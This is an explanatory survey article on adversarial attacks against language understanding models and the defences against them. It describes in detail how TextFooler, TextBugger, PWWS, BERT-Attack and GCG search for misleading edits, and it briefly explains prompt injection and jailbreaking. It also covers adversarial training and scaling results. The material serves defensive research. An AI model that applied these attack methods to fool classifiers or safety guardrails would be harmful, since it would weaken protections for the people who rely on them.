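# Adversarial defences for natural language understanding and how they compare across attack types

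## Attacks on language understanding models and how robustness is measured

Natural language understanding (NLU) covers the tasks in which a computer model must interpret a text. Three of these tasks recur in research on adversarial attacks. In sentiment classification, the model reads, say, "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat" and should answer "negative". In natural language inference, it receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A woman is slicing bread in her kitchen" entails "Someone is preparing food". In question answering, it receives a passage and a question. If the passage gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and the question is "When did the bridge open?", the model should answer "1932".

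Language understanding models often exceed 90% accuracy on standard tests, but small changes to the input can still make them fail. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that the model errs while a human reader would still give the original answer. Both conditions need checking, but researchers have checked whether humans keep the original answer far less often than whether the model errs. Most of the evidence concerns BERT, a 2018 encoder model whose base version has 110 million parameters, and its close relatives RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Results on models of that size are, by themselves, weak evidence about the largest language models in use today.

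### What the attacker changes

A character-level attack edits letters inside words. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses four such edits: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, or replacing a letter with one that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard. "Foolish" becomes "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh" or "fo0lish". A reader can still easily recognise the word, but an older classifier with a fixed dictionary treats it as unknown and loses the evidence it carried. BERT splits rare words into fragments, so a misspelling replaces one familiar unit with several less informative ones.

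A word substitution attack swaps whole words for near-synonyms. A sentence-level attack paraphrases, for instance by reordering an active sentence while keeping its content. Content injection adds new text without changing the original words. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to Wikipedia passages. In the bridge example, adding that a nearby tunnel opened in 1957 might lead the model to answer 1957. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, class such additions as sentence-level attacks, but they differ from paraphrases in the weakness they exploit. Synonyms and typos exploit a model's tendency to react too strongly to changes that do not matter. The distracting sentence exploits what Jia and Liang call overstability, the model's failure to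 tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. Training a model to ignore small edits addresses the first weakness but need not help with the second.

Attackers can also target language models that follow written instructions by placing a command in the text. For example, they might end a film review with an instruction to answer "positive" whatever the review contains. Such an attack is usually called prompt injection when the command is in material that the model should only process, and jailbreaking when a user writes a prompt to get an answer that the developer forbids. The task instruction itself ("Classify the following review") can also contain typos or be paraphrased, and a single such change can affect how the model classifies every text that follows.

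### How a word substitution attack works

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that implements 16 published attacks, breaks every attack into four parts: a goal, such as any wrong label; constraints on the altered text; a transformation that proposes edits; and a search method that chooses among them. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), is a convenient example because each part is simple.

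The search begins with a ranking. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text to the model and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. For a word w in a text X with the correct label Y, the importance score is

I(w) = P(Y | X) − P(Y | X without w).

If deleting a word is enough to change the label, the word's score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. The attack then removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them breaks the grammar.

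TextFooler starts with the highest-ranked word and looks up that word's 50 nearest neighbours among word vectors designed for finding synonyms. It keeps those with the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.7 (identical directions score 1), and tries each in the text. A separate sentence encoder compares each new text with the old one, and TextFooler discards candidates below a set similarity. If any remaining candidate changes the model's answer, TextFooler picks the one whose text is closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a reviewer's "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changes the classifier's answer.

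TextFooler relies heavily on its word ranking. On MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same proportion of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Removing the sentence-similarity check had a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%.

Other attacks follow the same outline but change individual steps. The version of TextBugger that uses only the model's outputs first finds the sentences that contribute most to the prediction, then ranks the words in them. For each word, it tries the four spelling edits and a replacement by a nearby word in the embedding space, such as "silly" for "foolish". It keeps the change that most lowers the model's confidence in its original prediction. TextBugger therefore combines character-level and word substitution attacks.

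Ren, Deng and colleagues introduced PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (2019). As *Semantic Stealth* (2024) explains, PWWS takes candidates from WordNet, a dictionary of synonym sets, and selects for each word the synonym that shifts the model's probability most. It then orders the words by a combination of their influence and the effect of that best swap. This takes many queries, because the program must try the synonyms of every word before it can decide which word to replace first. In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), the PWWS ordering beat simpler rankings, but a plain greedy search did 2.5% better on average and used fewer queries than PWWS in 8 of 15 cases.

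*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its replacement words from an ordinary BERT model instead of a synonym list. The attack ranks words by masking them, then uses the model to predict which words would fit in each position. The original word stays visible during prediction because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as likely. Against a BERT classifier on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, the attack reduced accuracy to 11.4% with an average of 454 queries, compared with 13.6% and 1,134 queries for TextFooler. However, a word can fit the context without preserving the meaning. Li and colleagues filter out antonyms for sentiment tasks but concede that some antonyms and unrelated words can still be used as replacements.

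### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has access to the model and its parameters, and can calculate which edit raises the error most. *HotFlip* (2017) does this for characters, and changing a single letter can be enough to change the model's prediction. An attacker without that access usually queries the model and uses its outputs to choose edits. TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack are score-based attacks, which need the probabilities that the model returns with its answer. In 2018, it was realistic to assume that commercial services returned these probabilities. Li and colleagues reported a 100% success rate with TextBugger on IMDB reviews against Amazon's text analysis service, and the companies they notified promised fixes.

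Many systems return only a label, so an attacker cannot track gradual drops in the model's confidence. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) presents an attack for this setting, known as decision-based or hard-label. Such attacks often start with a heavily altered text that already fools the model, then restore the original meaning while preserving the error, which takes many queries. *PivotAttack* (2026) works in the opposite direction, searching for the small group of words that holds the prediction in place and perturbing those first. In its experiments on older classifiers and large language models, it succeeded more often and with fewer queries than earlier hard-label attacks. *LBA* (2026) also concerns hard-label attacks with a small query budget, and still uses TextBugger and TextFooler as its score-based baselines. Withholding probabilities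 therefore stops TextFooler in its usual form but leaves attackers with other methods.

An attacker may also avoid querying the target by preparing texts against another model and hoping that they fool the target too. Jin and colleagues found that this works unevenly. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of IMDB reviews that had fooled a recurrent network, but only 59.3% of inference examples that had fooled ESIM, another inference model. A fixed set of old adversarial texts is therefore a much easier test of a defence than a fresh search against the defended model.

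The hardest test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the search around it. Some defences only obstruct the search, for example by making the model's output probabilities uninformative, and they stop helping once the attacker adjusts. Running TextFooler unmodified cannot distinguish this apparent robustness from real robustness.

### The measures

Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts and the model answers 920 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. The attacker skips the 80 texts that the model already gets wrong and changes 690 of the other 920 answers from right to wrong. That leaves 230 correct answers out of 1,000, so accuracy under attack is 23%. The attack success rate is 690 out of 920, or 75%.

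An attack's success rate depends on which inputs are in the denominator. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, define it as the percentage of the time that an attack can find a successful adversarial example for a given input, and their attacks start from correctly classified inputs. Jin and colleagues describe theirs as wrong predictions divided by the total number of adversarial examples. Applied to all 1,000 texts above, that wording would count the 80 original errors as successes and give a rate of 77%. Their own figures fit the narrower definition, though. On the inference dataset SNLI, TextFooler reduced the InferSent model's accuracy from 84.3% to 3.5%, a loss of 95.8% of the original accuracy, which matches the success rate they report. Reporting accuracy under attack alongside clean accuracy avoids the ambiguity.

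The performance drop rate expresses the loss as a share of clean accuracy: (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy. In the invented example it is (92 − 23) / 92, again 75%. The two rates can differ when a change applies to every text, as with a typo in the task instruction, because the change can also correct wrong answers. If such a typo breaks 300 of the 920 correct answers and corrects 20 of the 80 wrong ones, accuracy falls to 64% and the performance drop rate is 30%, although the typo made 33% of the originally correct answers wrong.

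Query count is the number of times an attacker queries the model for one text, usually reported as an average. It measures the effort an attack takes and limits what can be concluded from its success rate. Morris and colleagues ran two searches against BERT under the same constraints. TextFooler's greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of texts with 77 queries per text, while a genetic algorithm, which combines altered texts to produce new ones, succeeded on 95.0% with 3,226. A defence that raises the number of queries an attack needs may look strong when the attacker is limited to 100 queries but weak when the limit is 5,000, so a comparison needs to state the limit.

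Accuracy is harder to interpret when the system can decline to answer. In another invented example, a system receives 1,000 attacked texts, refuses 800 (a refusal rate of 80%) and answers 180 of the remaining 200 correctly. It answers only 18% of all the texts correctly, fewer than the undefended model's 23% in the first example, even though its accuracy on the texts it answers is 90%, close to the undefended model's performance on clean data.

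Both figures are correct. If a spam filter sends doubtful messages to a moderator, 800 refusals mean extra work but may still be a successful defence. In a service that people rely on for answers, that many refusals mean the attacker has nearly shut it down. Readers need the refusal rate, the accuracy on answered texts and the share of all texts answered correctly. They also need the refusal rate on unmodified texts, because a system that refused 80% of all texts, modified or not, would produce the same first three numbers.

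### Whether altered texts keep their meaning

All these measures count a changed answer as the model's mistake, but the new answer may be right if the edit changed the text's meaning. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's answer switched from positive to negative, which seems reasonable for the edited text.

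The attacks' designers had mostly reported reassuring results from human checks. Jin and colleagues had two judges label 100 TextFooler examples from each of two datasets, and the labels matched those of the originals for 92% of the review sentences and 85% of the inference pairs. Li and colleagues tested BERT-Attack with three annotators and 100 examples per task. Human accuracy fell only from 0.91 to 0.85 on IMDB, but from 0.90 to 0.70 on the inference dataset MNLI.

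Morris and colleagues asked a stricter question, whether the changes preserved the meaning. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings of each through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Raters saw both versions and scored their agreement from 1 to 5, and the researchers set the threshold at 4, "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, the genetic algorithm in its original form, averaged 2.70. The wording of the question matters because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things.

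"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" tightened TextFooler's constraints until its output met or nearly met the paper's standards. The new version requires a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and a grammar checker must find no new errors.

| Dataset | Success rate, original limits | Success rate, stricter limits | Meaning rating, before and after |
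|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| MR (review sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated |
| MNLI (inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated |

The table shows that an attack's success rate depends strongly on the limits placed on it. TextFooler's reported advantage over GeneticAttack came from looser limits, and under equal ones the genetic search did slightly better. The results under strict limits do not establish that BERT was robust all along, because these limits also reject many harmless replacements and an attacker doesn't have to respect them. Morris and colleagues write that their constraints are not necessarily right for every attack scenario.

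Three years later, a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), showed original and altered texts to 378 people. The altered texts came from nine word substitution attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers, and no text was longer than 50 words. Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. They suspected computer involvement in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals.

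Labelling accuracy varied widely around the average, depending on the attack. Participants labelled TextFooler's texts correctly in 85.9% of cases, which is not significantly below their accuracy on the original texts. The figure was 74.8% for PWWS and 71.1% for BERT-Attack. For BAE and CLARE, which draw their replacements from a masked language model, it was 55.4% each, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between positive and negative. Limiting the number of changed words does not solve this problem, since Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the size of the change and the correctness of the label, though larger changes did make participants more suspicious.

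TextFooler does poorly at preserving meaning in the 2020 study but well at preserving labels in the 2023 one. These findings are compatible because a rewrite can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. A clumsy rewrite of a bad review is usually still recognisable as a bad review, so many of TextFooler's successes in sentiment classification are real errors by the model. Small changes are more likely to affect the correct label in inference and fact verification, where replacing "kid" with "girl" can alter what follows from a sentence.

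Two later entries in attack competitions on misinformation detection had similar results. Manual graders judged that only 11% of the texts from *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) preserved the original meaning. For *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), they judged that 7% preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. In this second sample, 96% of the texts targeted a RoBERTa model that had already undergone adversarial training. A plausible explanation is that this training forces the attack to make cruder edits. If so, the model's measured accuracy under attack understates how well it handles edits that preserve the meaning.

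If people would give the original label to only 71.86% of the 690 flipped texts, about 496 are genuine errors and the success rate falls from 75% to 54%. Allowing for the untouched texts that people also mislabel brings it back to about 61%. This is a rough correction for short sentiment texts, based on an average of nine attacks. It would understate the success rate of TextFooler and overstate that of an attack like those in the misinformation competitions. It also doesn't account for whether a text looks suspicious, which matters when an attacker has to persuade a human reader but hardly matters when the text only has to get past an automatic filter.

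Published defences train the model on perturbed inputs, make it less confident, alter its internal representations, correct or reject suspicious texts, or prove that small edits cannot change its answer. Goyal and colleagues found that most of the research uses training on perturbed inputs.

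## Training on perturbed inputs

### Adding adversarial texts to the training data

Adversarial data augmentation prepares a model for an attack by running that attack on the training set. To defend against TextFooler, for example, a defender trains a classifier, attacks it with TextFooler and collects the altered texts that fool it. Each altered text keeps the label of its original, and the defender trains the classifier again on the original and altered texts together.

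Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested augmentation on a BERT classifier that sorts short news texts from the AG News dataset by topic. It raised accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 38.6% and lowered clean accuracy only from 94.5% to 94.4%. On IMDB's much longer film reviews, accuracy under attack rose only from 10.3% to 19.0%. The attacks in this study could replace at most 30% of the words in a news text and 10% in a film review, and each altered text needed a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.

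A text can be altered in too many ways to train on them all. A sentence with 20 replaceable words and four synonyms for each has 5^20 versions, about 95 trillion, and each successful attack adds only one of them to the training data. MixADA, a 2020 method, also trains on blends of two examples to try to cover more of the possibilities. Averaging two words is meaningless, according to the survey *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), so methods of this type average the vectors that represent the words inside the model. In the AG News test, MixADA reached 37.5% under TextFooler, slightly less than plain augmentation.

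The defender also has to guess which types of attack the model will face. TextFooler's output contains synonyms but no misspellings, so a model trained on it learns nothing directly about typos. According to the same survey, adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training, which is a narrower claim than general robustness.

Even if the defender correctly guesses a model's weak points, retraining can change them. Texts that fooled the old version may not fool the new one, and a fresh search will find others that do. The defender would therefore have to keep attacking the model as it learns. TextFooler needed an average of 317 queries per text against the undefended AG News classifier. At that rate, each pass through a training set of 100,000 texts would take about 32 million queries.

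### Searching among word vectors

Another form of adversarial training makes the search for a harmful change part of every training step. It has the following objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training text, y its correct label, X the text as the model represents it, and θ the model's parameters. The loss L grows as the model f_θ gives less probability to the correct label. The inner part searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most within the size limit ε. The outer part then changes the parameters to lower the loss under that perturbation. The search restarts after each parameter change, so the perturbations always target the current model.

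Researchers developed this method for images, where a program can make a pixel very slightly brighter and calculate how the loss changes. Words can't be changed in such small steps, since no word lies 1% of the way from "dull" to "tedious". The program has to try combinations of whole words instead. However, a language model first turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a list of numbers, its word vector, and a program can change those numbers by any amount. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) credits Miyato and colleagues with first applying this idea to text classification, in 2017. In the objective above, X is then the table of word vectors for the text, and δ is a table of the same shape.

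Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, give a further reason for perturbing vectors instead of words. A program that swaps words cannot easily tell whether the correct label has changed, and human checks are impractical during training. If the vectors move only slightly, one can assume that the label still holds. Zhu and colleagues also argue that an attacker who can change the vectors directly is strictly stronger than one who can only change the text, because some vectors correspond to no text.

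The perturbation covers a real substitution only if the limit ε is large enough to reach the substitute's vector. Some typos also split one token into several, which a table of fixed shape cannot reproduce. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, a comparison of defences, Wang and Lin (2025) report that researchers often attribute the limited success of these methods to perturbed vectors that do not represent real adversarial texts well.

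The standard way to carry out the inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. The program starts with a small random perturbation δ.
2. It runs the model on X + δ and calculates the gradient g, the direction of change in δ that raises the loss fastest.
3. It divides g by its own length, multiplies the result by a fixed step size a, and adds this to δ.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, the program shrinks it to length ε. This is the projection that gives the method its name.

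Steps 2 to 4 repeat K times, and the program then updates the model's parameters using the final X + δ. As a formula, one update is

δ_new = Π(δ + a · g / ‖g‖),

where Π stands for the projection and ‖g‖ for the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

In an invented two-dimensional example, let the perturbation δ be (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05, and let the gradient be (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing the gradient by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by a step size of 0.03 gives (0.018, 0.024). Adding this step to δ gives (0.048, 0.064), which has length 0.08. If the limit is 0.06, the projection multiplies both numbers by 0.75 and returns (0.036, 0.048). Only the gradient's direction affects the step, because its length is divided out.

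### What FreeLB and TAVAT change

Ordinary training runs the model forwards and backwards once per update, while PGD does so at each of its K steps. Zhu and colleagues observed that PGD wastes much of this computation. Each backward pass that calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to δ can also calculate the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, with almost no extra computation. PGD uses only the parameter gradient from the end of the search. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", averages the parameter gradients from all K steps and uses the result to make a single update.

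The model therefore learns from every point along the search path, as if the batch of training texts were K times larger. An earlier shortcut, FreeAT, changed the parameters after every step, so each perturbation was slightly out of date because the program had chosen it to fool the previous parameters. FreeLB avoids this by updating the parameters only after the search ends. Zhu and colleagues also recommend changing how dropout is applied. This common technique switches off random parts of the network during training, and they recommend switching off the same parts at all K steps because otherwise each step attacks a different network.

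FreeLB was designed to improve performance on ordinary test data, not security. In image recognition, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs, but on GLUE, a collection of nine language understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. The gain for the larger RoBERTa model was smaller, from 88.5 to 88.8. The focus on ordinary test data may explain why the usual limit on the perturbation was so tight.

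*TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020) stores a perturbation for each token in the vocabulary. When a token comes up again, the search for a new perturbation starts from the stored one, which the result then replaces. PGD and FreeLB start from random noise for every text, although a word such as "refund" often carries similar information in different texts.

The other change concerns the size limit. A single limit for the whole text doesn't distinguish between "terrible" and "the". TAVAT compares the length of each token's perturbation with the longest one in the text and scales its update by the ratio:

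n_i = ‖η_i‖ / max over j of ‖η_j‖,

where η_i is the perturbation of token i. If the longest perturbation in a text has length 0.10 and another token's has length 0.02, the second token's update shrinks to a fifth. An overall limit still applies afterwards, and TAVAT keeps an ordinary whole-text perturbation alongside the token-level one.

TAVAT raised BERT-base's GLUE score to 80.9, a larger gain than FreeLB's, but the two methods provided similar robustness. In Li and colleagues' AG News test, accuracy under TextFooler was 31.0% with TAVAT, 31.6% with FreeLB and 19.1% without a defence. Data augmentation, which used knowledge of the attack, reached 38.6%.

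### Confining perturbations to a word's synonyms

A size limit on the perturbation δ lets it point in any direction. In a word substitution attack, most of those directions lead away from every possible replacement, and a synonym whose vector is far from the original word's may fall outside the limit. ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination), from Dong and colleagues, instead restricts perturbations to a region defined by the word's synonyms. DNE (Dirichlet neighbourhood ensemble), introduced in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), does the same.

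The region is the convex hull of the word and its synonyms, meaning every weighted average of their vectors:

v̂ = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_T v_T, with every w_j ≥ 0 and all weights adding up to 1.

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains a word and all its permitted replacements. For "film", with "movie" and "picture" as its synonyms, it is a triangle with the three words at its corners. Earlier methods drew a box around the synonyms, which included a lot of unnecessary space.

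ASCC searches this convex hull for the weights that raise the loss most. It computes them from unrestricted numbers u_j with a softmax, w_j = exp(u_j) / Σ exp(u_k), which keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Gradient steps on the u_j therefore cannot move the weighted combination outside the hull, so the method needs no projection.

A point in the middle of the triangle isn't a word, so ASCC subtracts a penalty proportional to the entropy of the weights, −Σ w_j log w_j, from the quantity it maximises. The entropy is about 1.10 for three equal weights, about 0.39 for weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and zero at a corner, so the penalty pushes the search towards actual words. In one of Dong and colleagues' comparisons, accuracy under PWWS was 61.6% without the penalty and 75.7% with it. ASCC trains the model to classify the original text correctly and to give similar probabilities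 for the original and perturbed versions.

DNE first samples random points in the hull, drawing their weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. A parameter of the distribution controls whether the points lie near single words or near the average of all of them. From each point, DNE takes several gradient steps that increase the loss but stay inside the hull, and it trains the model on all the points it visits.

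DNE also averages the model's answers over random samples when it classifies a text. If an attacker has replaced "film" with "movie", however, the samples come from the region around "movie", which may overlap little with the region around "film". Zhou and colleagues therefore include synonyms of synonyms during training, but give them less than half the expected weight of direct synonyms to limit the loss of accuracy on clean text.

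Both methods update the vectors of synonyms together. When an attack picks one synonym and training adjusts only that word's vector, the synonyms' vectors can move apart. With a weighted average of the synonyms' vectors, a single update moves every vector that has a nonzero weight.

In the original experiments, Dong and colleagues tested a recurrent network on IMDB reviews against GeneticAttack, which replaces words with synonyms. Accuracy under attack was 1.0% with no defence, 20.1% after training on perturbations within an ordinary size limit, and 79.0% with ASCC.

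The difficulty is that someone must supply the synonyms before training. Zhou and colleagues based theirs on the substitutions that GeneticAttack's designers had proposed, so the defence prepared for the same kind of replacements that such an attack would try. Li and colleagues repeated the AG News test with and without this advantage:

| Method | Accuracy under TextFooler, attacker's synonym list | Accuracy under TextFooler, separate list |
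|---|---|---|
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

The two lists were fairly similar. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. An attacker can use another thesaurus, or a language model that proposes words from context, so the figures in the right-hand column are more realistic. They are slightly below what FreeLB achieved without a synonym list.

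### How far a perturbation can move

The disappointing results for PGD and FreeLB had another possible cause, the small limit ε. Li and colleagues derived how far the search could go without any limit. Each step has length a, because the program divides the gradient by its own length. By the triangle inequality, adding a step of length a to a perturbation can increase its length by at most a:

‖δ_1‖ ≤ ‖δ_0‖ + a

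‖δ_2‖ ≤ ‖δ_1‖ + a ≤ ‖δ_0‖ + 2a

‖δ_t‖ ≤ ‖δ_0‖ + t · a

After t steps, the size of the perturbation δ is at most its starting size plus t · a. Li and colleagues write the final bound as t · a, leaving out the small random start. The bound also holds with projection, which can only shorten δ.

With a starting size of 0.05 and a step size of 0.03, the perturbation can reach at most 0.05 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.20 after 5 steps and 0.05 + 30 × 0.03 = 0.95 after 30 steps. The perturbation reaches these sizes only if every step points in the same direction as the perturbation so far. A limit of 1 would have no effect in either case. A limit of 0.01 is smaller than a single step, so the projection would hold the perturbation at 0.01 or less however many steps the program took.

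The experiment that followed varied the limit for BERT classifiers trained on AG News:

| Method | Limit ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
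| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Removing the limit gave exactly the same results as a limit of 1, as expected from the bound. For PGD, loosening the limit more than doubled accuracy under TextFooler, with most of the gain between 0.01 and 0.1. Li and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack increase with the limit. Their figures support this well for PGD but less well for FreeLB, whose accuracy under BERT-Attack was highest at the tightest limit.

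Once the limit is gone, the number of steps controls the size of the search region. Li and colleagues named the resulting method FreeLB++. It drops FreeLB's projection and uses more steps, 30 for AG News and 10 for IMDB. Clean accuracy on AG News peaked at 5 steps, while accuracy under attack kept rising until about 30 and then declined. They argue that a short search leaves the model unprepared for strong attacks, while a very long one produces vectors that no longer resemble the original text, so the model learns from examples unlike the inputs it will receive.

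With 30 steps, FreeLB++ kept 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, 20 percentage points more than FreeLB. Under BERT-Attack it did slightly worse, with 41.8% compared with FreeLB's 43.9%. On IMDB it was clearly better than FreeLB against both attacks. The wider search therefore improved accuracy in most of these tests, but the size of the gain depended on the attack and the dataset.

There is also a theoretical argument for a wider search. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models. It proves an upper bound on their error under attack, and the bound falls as the training perturbations grow. This helps explain how training on shifted vectors can protect against attacks made of actual text. However, it doesn't predict the decline after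 30 steps, and the paper's experiments concern jailbreaks of generative models, not classifiers.

Later tests on other data were much less favourable to PGD. Wang and Lin trained BERT on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and attacked it with TextFooler in its default configuration. Accuracy under attack was 6.59% without a defence and 8.73% with PGD. Their nominal limit on perturbation size was 1, but they took 5 steps of 0.03 from a start of 0.05, so their perturbations could never exceed 0.20. A longer search might have helped. The difference in the attack probably matters too, because the 2021 study capped the share of words that TextFooler could replace. The large gain on AG News therefore does not show how well PGD performs against an attacker without such a cap.

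### Larger models

All the results so far come from models with at most a few hundred million parameters. Larger models have seen more text and usually perform better on clean data, so they might be harder to fool even without special training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using classifiers from two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion).

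Howe and colleagues replaced each model's output layer with a classification layer and trained the model on 20,000 examples per task. Two of the tasks were spam detection and the IMDB film reviews. The main attack was GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of the text. It therefore injects content, usually gibberish, rather than substituting words. They counted an attack as successful if it made a previously correct answer wrong.

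On IMDB, larger models seemed much harder to fool. GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but in less than 20% of cases against the largest. On the spam task, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference in a simple task of identifying the longer of two words. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were also mixed, with some benefit from size on IMDB and none on spam.

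Later work on related models also found that larger models were not reliably more robust. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the smaller safety classifier scored higher in both families compared. ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, while Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. This is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because released models of different sizes can also differ in their training.

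Attacking a larger model takes more computation, since each query requires more. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, its measure of how much an attacker gains per unit of computation fell by a factor of 19.7 for the jailbreak attack GCG but only 2.6 for another, JailBroken. The paper concludes that an increase in the computation an attacker needs does not necessarily bring an equivalent gain in robustness. These figures do not carry over directly to classifiers, because they measure attacks that draw harmful answers from chat models.

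Adversarial training had a much more reliable effect than size. Howe and colleagues returned to the approach of adding attacked texts to the training data, but ran the attack again in every round:

1. The program uses GCG to attack 200 training examples, aiming at the current version of the model, and adds the results to a pool.
2. It draws 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. From the fourth round on, 800 of them come from the pool, with a preference for recent examples and those with a high loss.
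3. It trains the model on these examples, makes the next attack stronger and starts again.

The attack must get stronger during training because a fixed attack soon stops finding errors. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean validation data usually stayed the same or improved. The protection also held when the researchers gave GCG twice as many iterations as in training. These results are strong against the attack used in training, but none of them involves synonyms or typos.

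Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each round used more. Large and small models improved at similar rates, so a large model that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

Howe and colleagues then compared how much computation the two sides need. For every model size tested, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to keep the success rate at 2%. At any fixed size, the attacker therefore gains if both sides double their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and the researchers suggest that the advantage could pass to the defender for sufficiently large models. This extrapolation assumes that the trend continues beyond 12 billion parameters.

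Generating the attacked texts takes a large share of the compute, and perturbing vectors instead reduces it at this scale too. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) goes further by generating perturbations with a pruned copy of the model, then tests the defence on the complete model. The experiments use sentiment and spam classifiers built from Pythia-1.4B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test attacks again add tokens to the end of the text, as the method assumes.

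There is far less evidence about word substitution for models of this size. Howe and colleagues mention an earlier study that found larger models resisted a substitution-based attack somewhat better. Wang and Lin left generative models out of their 2025 comparison because Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B classified unmodified texts less accurately than BERT and its relatives. The largest model they tested with TextFooler and TextBugger has 567 million parameters.

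## Training the model to be less confident

Some defences change the training objective to discourage extreme probabilities. Unlike adversarial training, they leave the model's training inputs unchanged. They require no attack or synonym list, and they add little computation to training.

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each possible label. The softmax function then turns the logits l into probabilities that add up to 1:

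P(c) = exp(l_c) / Σ exp(l_i)

If a film review gets a logit of 4 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the model gives "positive" a probability of 98.2%. This highest probability is the model's confidence. Ordinary training minimises −log P(correct label), which is 0.018 here if "positive" is correct. With logits of 7 and 0 it would be 0.0009, so training keeps widening the gap even when the answer is already right.

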